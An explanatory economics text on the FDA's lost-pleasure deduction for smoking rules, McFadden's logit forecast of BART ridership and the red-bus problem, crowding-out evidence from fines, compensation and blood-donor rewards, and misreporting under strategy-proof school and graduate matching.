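Here s is the health cost of a pack, b is the part of that cost smokers overlook, and t is the strength of the policy, measured as an equivalent tax per pack. The first pack people give up was costing them b more than it was worth to them, and the last was costing them b − t more, so the average excess is b − t/2. The share is close to b/s for a weak policy and negative if smokers overlook nothing.

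Accounts differ on what the FDA did, partly because the agency changed its method from one document to the next. The table shows how much of the health gain the agency cancelled in each document.

| FDA analysis | Deduction for lost enjoyment |
|---|---|
| Picture warnings, proposed rule, 2010 | 50% |
| Picture warnings, final rule, 2011 | 10% to 93% |
| E-cigarettes and cigars, proposed rule, 2014 | 67% to 84% |
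| E-cigarettes and cigars, final rule, 2016 | none calculated |
| Picture warnings, new final rule, 2020 | none calculated |

In the proposed rule, FDA (2010) halved the value of the extra years of life. It took this 50 per cent deduction from the economist David Cutler, described the model behind it as very simple, and asked for comments. Levy and colleagues describe the response. Health charities called the deduction "wholly improper and inappropriate", and an expert hired by the tobacco industry called it arbitrary. Frank Chaloupka, an economist who studies tobacco, said it should be no more than 10 per cent but didn't explain why. Kip Viscusi, whom tobacco companies had paid for his comment, argued that smokers already know the risks and may even overestimate them.

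For the final rule, FDA replaced the single figure with a range. At one end, it set b to Gruber and Köszegi's average tax of $2.17. Dividing that by their health cost of $30.45 leaves 7 per cent of the health gain, a deduction of 93 per cent. At the other end, it used Chaloupka's 10 per cent. FDA also tried a method that needs no deduction, based on what smokers will pay for help with quitting. Potential customers would pay an average of $175 for a programme that works 15 per cent of the time, so quitting is worth $175 / 0.15, or about $1,170, to them.

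The estimated gains depended heavily on the method. With future benefits discounted at 3 per cent a year, smokers' own gains came to about $370 million under the quitting method, less than the rule's cost of about $434 million. With a deduction of 10 per cent, the gains could reach nearly $25 billion. The agency used the midpoint between its lowest and highest figures as its main estimate. The midpoints were between 46 and 49 per cent of the full gains, so the deduction in the main estimate was still slightly more than half.

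Critics often quote another figure from the 2014 proposal to regulate e-cigarettes and cigars. Levy and colleagues give the deduction as 67 to 84 per cent, while researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2014) and elsewhere put it at 70 per cent in a comment to the agency.

### Whether to count the pleasure at all

By then, some prominent economists wanted to drop the deduction. Chaloupka (2012), in *Tobacco Product Regulation*, had argued that smokers are imperfectly informed, usually start as adolescents and do not keep to their own plans. Chaloupka, Warner and Acemoğlu reported in *An Evaluation of FDA's Analysis of the Costs and Benefits* that a group of economists who met in early 2014 thought the agency had substantially underestimated the net benefits of the warnings. In 2015 Chaloupka, Gruber and Warner wrote that lost pleasure should not count as a cost, because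 most smokers started young and most regret it.

Gruber had a more personal complaint, telling Reuters that FDA's approach was "a misapplication of my work", according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Top Economists Tell FDA Its…*. He had a point, because he and Köszegi had estimated the cost of one kind of mistake, in a mild form, to show that cigarette taxes were too low. FDA had used the result to suggest that smokers might lose 93 per cent of what they gained by quitting. But the agency presented that figure only as one end of a range, and said that the figure left out other kinds of mistake. It also calculated that a tax of $5 to $10 a pack, which Gruber had suggested elsewhere, would leave about 24 per cent of the health gain.

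The agency defended counting some loss of consumer surplus, arguing that people's surplus changes when they buy less of a product after a policy change, whatever one calls what they have given up. It also quoted its critics' earlier work. Gruber and Köszegi had called smoking "a short-term pleasure". Warner had written with David Mendez that cigarettes give smokers relaxation, better concentration and companionship, and that people in tobacco control who deny this either never smoked or have "selective memory".

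A deduction of zero is hard to defend for adults who already smoke. Someone who regrets starting at 16 may still get a lot out of a cigarette at 45, even if only relief from craving, and will miss it. Zero is much easier to defend for teenagers who never start, because they have no habit to miss and most of the smokers surveyed in 2014 wished they had never started. FDA thought that never starting was probably worth much more than quitting, but each of its estimates applied the same percentage to both groups.

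Levy and colleagues recommend dropping the deduction for a different reason. They propose estimating how much people would smoke if they were informed and unbiased, then measuring the change in consumer surplus from that baseline. This method is tidier, but the result still depends on b, which cannot be inferred from sales figures alone.

A court blocked the warnings in 2012 because FDA had not shown that they would reduce smoking. It did not rule on lost pleasure, and FDA has mostly avoided the question since. For its final e-cigarette rule in 2016, FDA calculated only how large the benefits would have to be to cover the costs. *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements (Final Rule)* (2020) takes the same approach to a new set of picture warnings. It estimates that the benefits would cover the costs if the information on each pack were worth about one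 cent.

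## Forecasting train ridership, and the bus that changed colour

A theory can misdescribe smokers and still help to forecast how they will respond to a tax. Rational-agent models have done best at forecasting. In one well-known success, the American economist Daniel McFadden predicted how many people in the San Francisco Bay Area would commute to work on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway due to open in the early 1970s.

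Planners at the time relied on gravity models, which divided a city into zones and assumed that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, explains that these models discard useful facts, such as whether a household has a car free when someone needs to leave. They are also little help with a railway that doesn't exist yet. McFadden's team adopted the motto "Zones don't travel; people travel" and modelled individual commuters instead.

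### Utility with a random part

The team's models start from *random utility*. A commuter's utility from travelling by mode i is

U_i = v_i + ε_i

Here v_i depends on things the researcher can measure, such as the fare and the walk to the stop. The ε_i (epsilon) covers everything else, such as a dislike of crowds or a heavy toolbox. The commuter takes the mode with the highest U. The researcher cannot see ε, so they can only work out how likely it is that the commuter will choose each mode.

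The idea came from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who suggested in 1927 that a person making a comparison draws a scale of values at random and picks whatever scores highest on it. McFadden (1976) pointed out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that the formulas are the same if each person's tastes are fixed, tastes vary between people, and the researcher samples people at random. Economists preferred that reading because it let them keep assuming that preferences are stable. The randomness then represents what the researcher doesn't know about a commuter, who may have no doubts about what to choose.

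To get a usable formula, assume that the ε for each mode is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Suppose the draw for mode i is x. Mode i wins if the draw for every other mode j is below x + v_i − v_j. Because the draws are independent, the chance of this is a product with one factor for each rival. Multiplying it by the density of the distribution at x gives

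e^(−x) × exp(−S e^(−x)), where S is the sum of e^(v_j − v_i) over all modes, including i

Integrating over every possible x gives 1/S, which is the same as

P_i = e^(v_i) / (e^(v_1) + e^(v_2) + … + e^(v_n))

This is the logit choice rule. It predicts almost the same choice for everyone when the measured differences are large compared with the random part, and a nearly even split when they are small.

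*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) reports how the rule performed. Kenneth Train, who like McFadden worked at Berkeley, fitted it to 771 workers surveyed before BART opened. They drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to a bus. Each extra minute on foot lowered v by about 0.069, so adding ten minutes of walking to the day's round trip would halve the odds of taking the bus instead of driving. Commuters disliked a minute of walking about as much as losing two and a half minutes' pay. They disliked a minute on the bus as much as losing slightly less than a minute's pay, and a minute in their own car as much as losing more than two minutes' pay. Train attributed the high figure for driving to rush-hour traffic.

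### The forecast

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of all work trips. McFadden describes it as a loose calculation from gravity models "with a dollop of BART boosterism". His team surveyed commuters in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973 and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. McFadden gives this comparison for journeys to work.

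| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

McFadden added that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of being able to reach the station by car or bus. It had also expected too many people to keep using buses.

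Kenneth Train's results from 1977 show that the errors did not cancel out. The figures of 6.3 and 6.2 per cent leave out everyone who walked to a BART station, and the full results look much worse.

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% |

With the walkers included, the model's forecast was closer to the official 15 per cent than to what happened. To test the rest of the model, Train removed walking to BART from the options, along with the four people in the sample who had done it, and the shares then came out close to those observed. Removing them was a sensible way to locate the fault, but nobody could have known to do it in 1972. Train also ran the calculation on a sample of workers taken after BART opened, though McFadden had made a projection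 beforehand, which ACCESS Magazine (2016) puts at about half of BART's own. The match to a tenth of a point was partly luck, because the 6.2 per cent is only about 39 people, and chance alone could have moved it by two points in either direction.

The forecast for walkers failed because, apart from the measured times and costs, it treated a walk to a BART station like a walk to a bus stop. Since car parks surrounded many of the stations, Train checked whether commuters minded the walk itself more, and found no clear difference. Something the surveys had not measured was putting people off. The forecast probably had too many bus passengers because its simulated bus network for 1975 was the plan for 1980 with the extra lines taken out, and nobody had lengthened the walks to match.

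McFadden thinks simple models of self-interest often forecast travel roughly correctly because people learn habits that keep their choices close to their own interests, such as adding up distances on a map instead of judging them by eye. This is close to Friedman's argument about billiard players. It fits commuting well, because people make the same trip every day and soon notice a bad route. It fits less well when a station is new and nobody has yet tried walking to it.

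### The red bus

Another possible culprit was the logit rule itself, which has a flaw that anyone can find with a pencil. Suppose 1,000 commuters can drive or take a blue bus, and 500 do each, so that v is the same for both. The bus company now adds a red bus that is identical to the blue one except for its paint. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit models*, works out what the rule predicts:

P_car = e^v / (e^v + e^v + e^v) = 1/3

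The logit rule predicts that the number of drivers would fall from 500 to 333, so 167 people would switch to the bus only because some buses are now red. In reality, all 500 drivers would keep driving, and the bus passengers would split between the two colours, with 250 on each. If the company ran buses in nine colours, the logit rule would put 900 of the 1,000 commuters on them.

Dividing one choice probability by another shows where this comes from:

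P_car / P_blue = e^(v_car) / e^(v_blue)

The red bus does not appear in this ratio, so adding it cannot change the odds between the car and the blue bus. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) for choice probabilities. The odds were even before, so they must stay even, and since the two buses are identical, each of the three options gets a probability of one third.

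IIA follows from the assumption that the random draws are independent. Under that assumption, the red bus gets its own draw, which gives public transport a second chance to be chosen over the car. But someone who drives because they drop a child at school on the way has the same reason to ignore both buses, so the two draws should be almost identical.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed IIA as an axiom of choice in 1959. The economist Gerard Debreu objected in a review of Luce's book the following year, and *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) credits him as the first to do so. McFadden illustrated the objection with a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. Suppose people split evenly between any two of the three. Any model that gives each option a single average score must then score all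 three alike and predict a third each, although half the people want the pony. Replacing the exponentials with another formula would not help, because the model needs information about which options resemble each other.

Readers could reject this prediction without surveying bus passengers. As with the enormous bets in Rabin's theorem, they could follow the arithmetic and still not believe the answer. But Rabin's theorem cast doubt on the idea that people judge a bet by their total wealth. Here, a driver who ignores a repainted bus is still maximising utility, and the mistake is in what the researcher assumed about the unmeasured part of that utility.

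BART resembled the red bus in that it was a new form of public transport alongside an old one, and the logit model did overestimate total use of public transport, by 37 per cent. Train tried two models without IIA, in which commuters first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then choose a form of public transport. These overestimated public transport use by 35 and 22 per cent, so IIA may have caused some of the error but probably not most of it. The team also relied on IIA to take a model fitted to four ways of travelling and apply it to seven.

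### Models in which the buses are alike

Moshe Ben-Akiva in 1973 and McFadden in 1978 introduced the *nested logit* model. The researcher groups similar options into a nest, and options in the same nest share part of their random draw. Ransom, in *Lecture 5 GEV*, gives the formula for the car and the two buses:

P_car = e^(v_car) / [e^(v_car) + (e^(v_red/λ) + e^(v_blue/λ))^λ]

Lambda (λ) is 1 when the buses' draws are independent and approaches 0 as the draws become identical. It is unrelated to the λ used for loss aversion. If every v is 0, the car's share is 1 / (1 + 2^λ), which gives these numbers for the 1,000 commuters.

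| λ | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain logit) | 333 | 333 |
| 0.5 | 414 | 293 |
| 0.1 | 483 | 259 |
| Close to 0 | 500 | 250 |

The researcher has to decide in advance which options belong together, which is easy with buses and harder with a railway that some people drive to. The researcher also needs a value for λ, but while the blue bus is the only bus, λ cancels out of the formula and can't be estimated from a survey of these commuters' choices. A forecaster has to use an estimate from a city with two kinds of bus, or guess. Ransom notes that IIA still holds inside a nest. If a yellow bus starts running along part of the red bus's route, it should take passengers mainly from the red bus, but a model with all three in one nest predicts that it will take the same proportion of passengers from the red and blue buses.

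*Mixed logit* gives a similar answer by letting tastes differ. Suppose 500 of the commuters value the car 4 units above any bus, and the other 500 value it 4 units below. Each group follows the plain logit rule, including IIA. With only the blue bus running, about 98 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second drive, for a total of 500 drivers. Adding the red bus lowers those shares to 96.5 and 0.9 per cent, or 487 drivers. Mixed logit therefore predicts that 13 people stop driving, compared with 167 under plain logit, because hardly anyone was close to indifferent between car and bus.

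McFadden discussed models with varying tastes in 1976, when a version with normally distributed tastes was impractical for more than four options. Researchers now usually approximate mixed logit probabilities by simulation. McFadden and Train later proved that a mixed logit model can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as a researcher is likely to need. The proof guarantees that a suitable mixture exists, but the researcher still has to choose which tastes vary and how they are distributed. An even split between car and blue bus could come from two groups with strong opposing preferences or from 1,000 people who barely care. To tell which, a researcher would need to observe choices from different sets of options, or repeated choices by the same people.

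In 1984 Jerry Hausman and McFadden published a test of IIA. The researcher fits the logit model to everyone, then drops an option along with the people who chose it, and fits the model again. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance.

Suppose both buses run throughout a city, but roadworks delay the red one in half of it. In the unaffected half, 500 of 1,000 commuters drive and 250 take each bus. In the other half, 500 still drive, but 450 take the blue bus and 50 the red. Among bus passengers alone, the delay cuts the odds of choosing red over blue by a factor of 9. A logit model fitted to all 2,000 commuters, treating the buses as alike apart from the delay, gives a factor of about 7.6. IIA implies that some of the people who left the red bus would start driving. None did, so the model's estimate is a compromise between fitting the split among bus passengers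 and fitting the number of drivers.

The test works here because the buses differ in something besides colour. If the roadworks had delayed both equally, dropping the red bus would have left the estimates unchanged, and the test would not have detected the failure of IIA. A company that has not yet bought the red bus also cannot use the test.

Economists accepted these repairs with little resistance, perhaps because they didn't have to change their assumptions about people. Fehr and Schmidt had to add a dislike of inequality to the model, and Gruber and Köszegi had to add a conflict between a person's present and future selves. But users of nested logit can still assume that commuters pursue their own interests, and can recover the old model by setting λ to 1.

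The method spread beyond commuting. Economists use nests to study both the personal computer market and elections, where a new candidate draws votes mainly from a rival with a similar platform. AI researchers use the plain logit rule to train systems to infer what people want from their choices. According to McFadden, planners in London, Paris and Hong Kong were using discrete-choice models in their work by 2002, but as far as he knew, BART's own managers had not noticed any change since 1970.

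## Fines and payments that produced the opposite of what was intended

In McFadden's models, a fare is only a cost to the traveller. One of the oldest predictions in economics rests on the same assumption, that people do less of something when its price rises and more of it when someone pays them to do it. Suppose a parent gains v from collecting a child late and pays p for doing so. The parent is late only if v is above p, so raising p can make a late parent punctual but can't make a punctual parent late. Around the end of the 1990s, economists reported one case in which a fine seemed to make people late and another in which an offer of money seemed to make people less willing to do what they would be paid for.

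### A fine for late parents

Private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, closed at four o'clock. If parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children, and the contract included no penalty. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals at ten centres over 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. Parents paid the owner with the monthly bill, and the teacher who stayed behind got none of the money. At the start of the seventeenth week, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

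The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

| | Weeks 1–4 (before) | Weeks 5–8 (fine) | Weeks 9–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

While the fine was in force, the six centres averaged 16.4 late arrivals a week, about twice as many as before. Each had about 34 children, so the share of late collections rose from roughly one in 20 to one in nine by the later weeks. The sample of ten centres is small, but lateness rose more at each of the six with a fine than at any of the four without one. If the fine had made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 210 times.

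The 1998 preliminary draft of Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* covers eleven centres, one more than the published paper, and seven of them had the fine. At the extra centre, parents were late about six times a week before and during the fine and five times a week afterwards. The published paper cites incomplete records for leaving out two of the original twelve centres, while the draft cited them for only one. With the extra centre included, the centres with the fine averaged 7.8 late arrivals a week before it, 14.9 during it and 16.8 after, so lateness still rose overall, though parents at the extra centre apparently did not respond to the fine.

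Ariel Rubinstein, an Israeli game theorist, found the result hard to believe and asked how Gneezy and Rustichini had collected the data. Econlib quotes him complaining that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini responded with *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a follow-up at ten centres whose managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again at the six centres with a fine, and rose further once the fine ended. This time they had data on each family, and the increase was largest among families who were already often late. The follow-up is useful support for the original result, but the same two economists ran both studies.

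In 2020, legal scholars attempted an independent test of the Haifa result by describing the day-care centre to people online and asking what they would do. The respondents said a fine would make them late less often and they would return to their old habits once it ended. They showed very little sign of losing their social motives. This counts against the Haifa result but doesn't refute it, since people's guesses about an imaginary fine may just repeat the common-sense prediction that the Haifa parents contradicted.

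### Money for accepting nuclear waste

The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported the other case in 1997. They surveyed 305 people who lived near a possible site for a nuclear-waste repository. Interviewers asked them to suppose that Nagra, the cooperative in charge of disposing of Swiss nuclear waste, had proposed a repository for low- and medium-level waste in their community, that federal experts had examined the plan, and that parliament had decided to go ahead. They then asked whether the residents would accept the repository at a town meeting. The interviewers repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 a year in compensation.

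Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that 50.8 per cent of respondents accepted the repository without compensation, but only 24.6 per cent accepted it with compensation. In a second survey, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent, a drop of about a third, compared with about half in the first survey.

The size of the payment made no difference. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also made a better offer, of up to $8,700 a year, to everyone who had refused the first, and only one person accepted. This suggests that residents weren't haggling, although some may have been holding out for a third offer.

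Answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to living beside a repository, and because the same people answered both questions, the second question may have made them reconsider their first answer. Switzerland has since picked a different site, and the host region can expect about 800 million francs in compensation, according to The Swiss Times' *The most important questions and answers on the nuclear waste repository*. The Swiss Times' *68 percent of those affected accept deep geological repository in Stadel ZH* (2024) reports that in a survey for Nagra, 68 per cent of people in that region accepted the repository, and 71 per cent of people across the country thought compensation was fine if it was not "excessive". A majority can therefore support a repository that comes with compensation, at least in a survey commissioned by the organisation that wants to build it. The figures cannot show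 whether support would have been higher without the money.

### Why a price might backfire

One explanation is that people judge how serious an act is by the price put on it. The ten-shekel fine was small compared with the fines of 75 shekels for illegal parking and 360 shekels for failing to clean up after a dog. Ten shekels would have bought 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting. Parents who had thought of lateness as a serious imposition could reasonably conclude that the centre considered it a minor one.

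Another explanation is that money replaces a sense of duty. Economists and psychologists say that an incentive *crowds out* a motive when it weakens a reason people already had for acting. Before the fine, parents may have thought that the teacher who waited was doing them a favour they should not abuse. Afterwards, they may have thought that they were buying extra childcare and that there was no shame in buying more. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed and the teacher was again waiting for free. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini added another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and conceded that needing three norms to explain three facts was not ideal.

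"Pay Enough, or Don't Pay at All" found some support for this in a separate experiment. Students received 60 shekels for taking part and answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Some also got 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer, while others heard nothing about further payment. The students who got 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than every other group, including those paid nothing for their answers.

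*Blood donor incentives* (2010) describes the idea that people give partly to be well regarded, and that a reward makes it harder for others to tell whether they gave out of generosity. In *The Price of a Price* (2004), Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst built a model in which altruists and egoists all want approval. In that model, paying people to contribute can reduce the number who do, and stopping the payment does not restore the old norm and might even reduce contributions further.

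Neither explanation fits the Swiss survey perfectly, because the sums offered were large. Residents might have inferred that no government would offer thousands of dollars a year for something harmless. Or they may have seen the offer as a bribe and refused it on principle, much as people in the ultimatum game refuse an insulting share. The difference matters for policy because good evidence of safety might persuade residents who took the money as a warning, but it would not persuade those who felt they were being bribed.

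### A self-interested parent who learns from the fine

Gneezy and Rustichini also showed that a parent with no sense of duty could behave like the parents in Haifa. In their game, a strict owner can expel a child, while a mild owner can only charge a fine. Parents do not know which kind of owner they have, so they limit how often they are late to be safe. If the owner then announces a fine, parents conclude that the owner is mild and that a fine is the worst that can happen.

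A simplified version shows when this effect outweighs the fine. Let f be the fine, q the chance, in the parent's view, that the owner is strict, and L the average loss from being late once under a strict owner. Then

cost of being late = f + qL

Suppose a strict owner expels a child after one late arrival in 50, and finding another centre would cost the parent 2,000 shekels. L, the expected cost of each late arrival under a strict owner, is then 40 shekels. The parent first thinks the owner is equally likely to be strict or mild, but after reading the notice puts the chance that the owner is strict at 10 per cent.

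| | Fine | Chance of a strict owner | Cost of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 0 | 50% | 20 |
| During the fine | 10 | 10% | 14 |
| After the fine | 0 | 10% | 4 |

A parent who gains 16 shekels from an extra half-hour at work is punctual before the fine is introduced, but late while it is in force and after it is removed. The fine backfires because it costs the parent 10 shekels but removes 16 shekels' worth of worry. A fine of 25 shekels would keep this parent punctual even if it removed as much worry, because the fine and the remaining worry would total 29 shekels.

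The Haifa parents may have acted contrary to the standard prediction while still choosing rationally. The prediction assumes that a fine changes the price of late pickup and nothing else, including what parents believe. Structural models can go wrong in the same way if, for example, parents take a payment for schooling as a sign that the school is bad.

The learning story does not easily explain the last four weeks. Removing the fine cuts the cost of being late from 14 shekels to 4, so parents who value being late at somewhere between those amounts should now start coming late. Yet lateness hardly changed at the original centres. Gneezy and Rustichini avoided this problem by assuming that being late was always worth more than the fine, so no parents fell in that range. Their second study did find a further rise in lateness, which fits the numbers above better.

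The parents' beliefs could also have moved the other way. The notice said that the authority for private day-care centres had approved the fine, and a nervous parent might have taken this as the start of a crackdown. In that case q would rise, and the fine would discourage lateness both directly and through fear of further penalties. A modeller with enough freedom to choose what people infer can use learning to explain either an increase or a decrease in lateness, much as a modeller free to choose people's tastes could explain almost any split in the ultimatum game.

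Gneezy and Rustichini suggested another reason lateness might persist. If a teacher already has to stay for one child, a second late parent causes very little extra trouble. Once several parents are regularly late, the others have less reason to hurry, with or without a fine. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

### Paying for blood

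The British social researcher Richard Titmuss had made the argument about crowding out decades earlier, in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He argued that paying for blood drives away more donors than it attracts and lowers the quality of the blood. According to *A fair exchange* (2023), Gary Becker and Richard Posner later objected that the United States, which paid some donors, was collecting more blood per person at the time. Comparisons between countries settle little, because the countries differ in many other ways. Titmuss's view was nevertheless influential, and for decades the World Health Organization's guidelines opposed economic rewards for donors.

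In 2013, the economist Mario Macis and two colleagues reviewed newer evidence on rewards that blood services had offered to actual donors in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina. Of 19 rewards, which ranged from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work, 18 increased donations. Where researchers could compare rewards of different value, the more valuable ones increased donations more. The Italian day off raised annual donations by 40 per cent, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*. The studies that looked at safety found no sign of worse blood.

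The only reward that failed was a free cholesterol test, even though it had been among the most popular when earlier researchers asked people what would persuade them to give. This is a good reason to be careful with answers to hypothetical questions, including those in the Swiss survey and the online version of the day-care study.

*The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, a study in Argentina by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, found that only the more valuable rewards brought in extra blood donations. Blattman's *Markets in bloody everything* quotes a study of nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives. That study found that rewards increased donations without attracting more ineligible donors, but a substantial part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive.

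*Rewarding Altruism?*, by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, reports a field experiment with nearly 100,000 people in which offering rewards raised donations overall. But there was still some crowding out, since people who received a surprise reward were less likely to give afterwards than people who received none. They had already decided to donate before learning of the reward, so it could only affect how they felt about donating again. An advertised reward may have the same drawback, but it also attracts donors.

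A meta-analysis from the same year was less encouraging. *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) pooled peer-reviewed experiments that compared people who had been offered an incentive with people who had not. According to *A fair exchange*, incentives had no effect on the likelihood of donating. Titmuss had predicted a fall, which the pooled experiments did not show, although *A fair exchange* takes the result as support for him at first sight. The evidence was also limited, and some of the incentives were not financial. Macis and colleagues drew on a wider range of field studies, including some that were not experiments and several they had run themselves. The larger field studies seem the better guide to what blood services can expect, though probably not to the exact size of the effect.

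Rewards may still make donated blood less safe, depending on what the reward is for. *Wellness testing in blood donation* (2026) warns that donors who come for free health tests have a reason to hide anything that would get them turned away. In one Brazilian study, people who gave blood to get an HIV test were less likely to disclose risky behaviour than regular volunteers. Many of the rewards that Macis reviewed avoided this problem because everyone who turned up received them, whether or not they could give blood.

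### When the ordinary price effect wins

Bolle cites a 1999 overview of 128 psychology studies by Edward Deci and colleagues as overwhelming evidence for crowding out. Those experiments mostly measured how interested people remained in a task, such as a puzzle, after the reward ended. A blood service or a day-care centre usually cares more about what people do while the incentive is in force, and a reward can work very well then even if it reduces some of their interest later. Gneezy, in *Incentive based interventions*, has since described the record as mixed, with incentives having no effect in some cases and backfiring in others.

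The size of a fine matters. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would make parents punctual. They noted that many American day-care centres charge a high fee that grows with each minute of delay, and that delays there seemed to be rare, though they had not measured them. These centres also announce the fee at the start of the year, so it doesn't replace an unwritten understanding with parents. A higher cigarette tax is similar. Cigarettes have always had a price, few people smoke from a sense of duty that a tax could displace, and smokers learn little about smoking from a tax rise that isn't already on the packet.

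How a payment is presented can also matter. Macis suggests that donors may have seen their T-shirts and gift cards as thanks rather than wages. The Swiss nuclear industry now takes a similar approach in swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation*, which presents payments to the host region as recognition of its contribution to a national task.

It is harder to say which labels work. *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) used a version of the dictator game in which one player could take money from another. Some players faced a fee before taking the money, and others faced a fine of the same value afterwards. The fee reduced the amount they took, while the fine had no significant effect overall. This is closer to the opposite of what the usual reading of the Haifa study implies. On that reading, parents felt free to be late because they saw the fine as a price, so calling a charge a price from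 the start should make things worse.

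## Matching systems in which people lie although honesty is best

Economists who design systems for assigning students to schools have tried to make honesty every applicant's best strategy, whatever the other applicants do, so that they don't have to guess how people will behave. State schools don't charge, so the designers can't use prices. Instead, applicants rank the places they want, and a computer assigns the places using a fixed procedure. Economists call a procedure *strategy-proof* if no participant can gain by reporting false preferences. The best-known example is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Economists have proved that applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences under deferred acceptance, but many do so anyway.

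### How deferred acceptance works

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are applying to three programmes, North, South and West, each with one place. The table shows how the applicants and programmes rank each other.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South | West |
| Ben | North | West | South |
| Carla | South | North | West |
| North | Carla | Ben | Ana |
| South | Ana | Carla | Ben |
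| West | Ben | Ana | Carla |

In each round, every applicant without a place applies to the highest programme on their list that has not yet rejected them. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects any others.

1. Ana and Ben apply to North, and Carla applies to South. North keeps Ben and rejects Ana.
2. Ana applies to South, which prefers her to Carla and rejects Carla.
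3. Carla applies to North, which prefers her to Ben and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to West, which is free. Everyone now has a place, so the places become final.

The result is *stable*, meaning no applicant prefers another programme that has a free place or has taken someone it ranks below that applicant. Ana would rather be at North, but North has taken Carla, whom it ranks above her.

Ana cannot do better by lying, and *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (2022) gives a short explanation. It leaves Ana out and runs the procedure with programmes approaching applicants instead of the other way round. Ben ends up at North, Carla at South, and West stays empty. Ana's options are the programmes that prefer her to what they ended up with. North prefers Ben, but South prefers her to Carla, and West has nobody, so she can have South or West. Deferred acceptance gives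 her whichever of these she ranked higher. Her list does not affect which options she has, so she can do no better than get the one she likes best, and an honest list gets her that. If she lists only North, she gets nothing, and if she lists North and then West, she gets West.

Designers therefore predicted that applicants who understood the system would rank places honestly. Honest ranking would remove the advantage of families who are good at gaming it. It would also give economists unusually good data on revealed preference, because an honest list shows a whole ranking, while a purchase shows only the buyer's favorite option.

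The American system for matching new doctors with hospitals had used a version of the procedure since the early 1950s, a decade before Gale and Shapley's paper. In that version the hospitals made the offers, so students could sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, although the organisers had said otherwise. Alvin Roth later helped redesign the system so that students applied to hospitals. School districts in Boston, New York and elsewhere also adopted strategy-proof procedures.

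### Applicants who turned down scholarships

Only applicants know what they want, so a dishonest list usually looks just like an honest one. Graduate admissions in psychology in Israel were a rare exception. Until 2014, programmes there phoned applicants in three rounds, and an applicant with one offer often had to choose between accepting it and waiting for a better one. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer wanted a system that was both stable and strategy-proof for applicants, so they replaced the phone rounds with a form of deferred acceptance, as they describe in *Redesigning the Israeli Psychology Master's Match* (2017).

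Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. An applicant could, for example, rank University A with funding first, University B without funding second, and University A without funding third. The master's scholarships ranged from about $2,000 to $23,000 a year. They were prestigious and had no conditions, and programmes never saw anyone's list. Anyone willing to take the unfunded place should therefore have ranked the funded one above it.

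In 2016 Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer reported in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* that applicants had misreported their preference for funding in 137 (19.5 per cent) of the 704 lists that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones. About half of the 137 lists ranked the funded place below the unfunded one, and about half left it out. Every email from the matching system had told applicants that false preferences could only hurt them, and a warning appeared if they ranked only the funded or only the unfunded version of a place.

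Of 289 lists that included several of these programmes, 24 ranked the funded place higher at one programme and not at another. A few people might really have preferred to do without a scholarship, but these mixed rankings are hard to explain by any attitude to scholarships.

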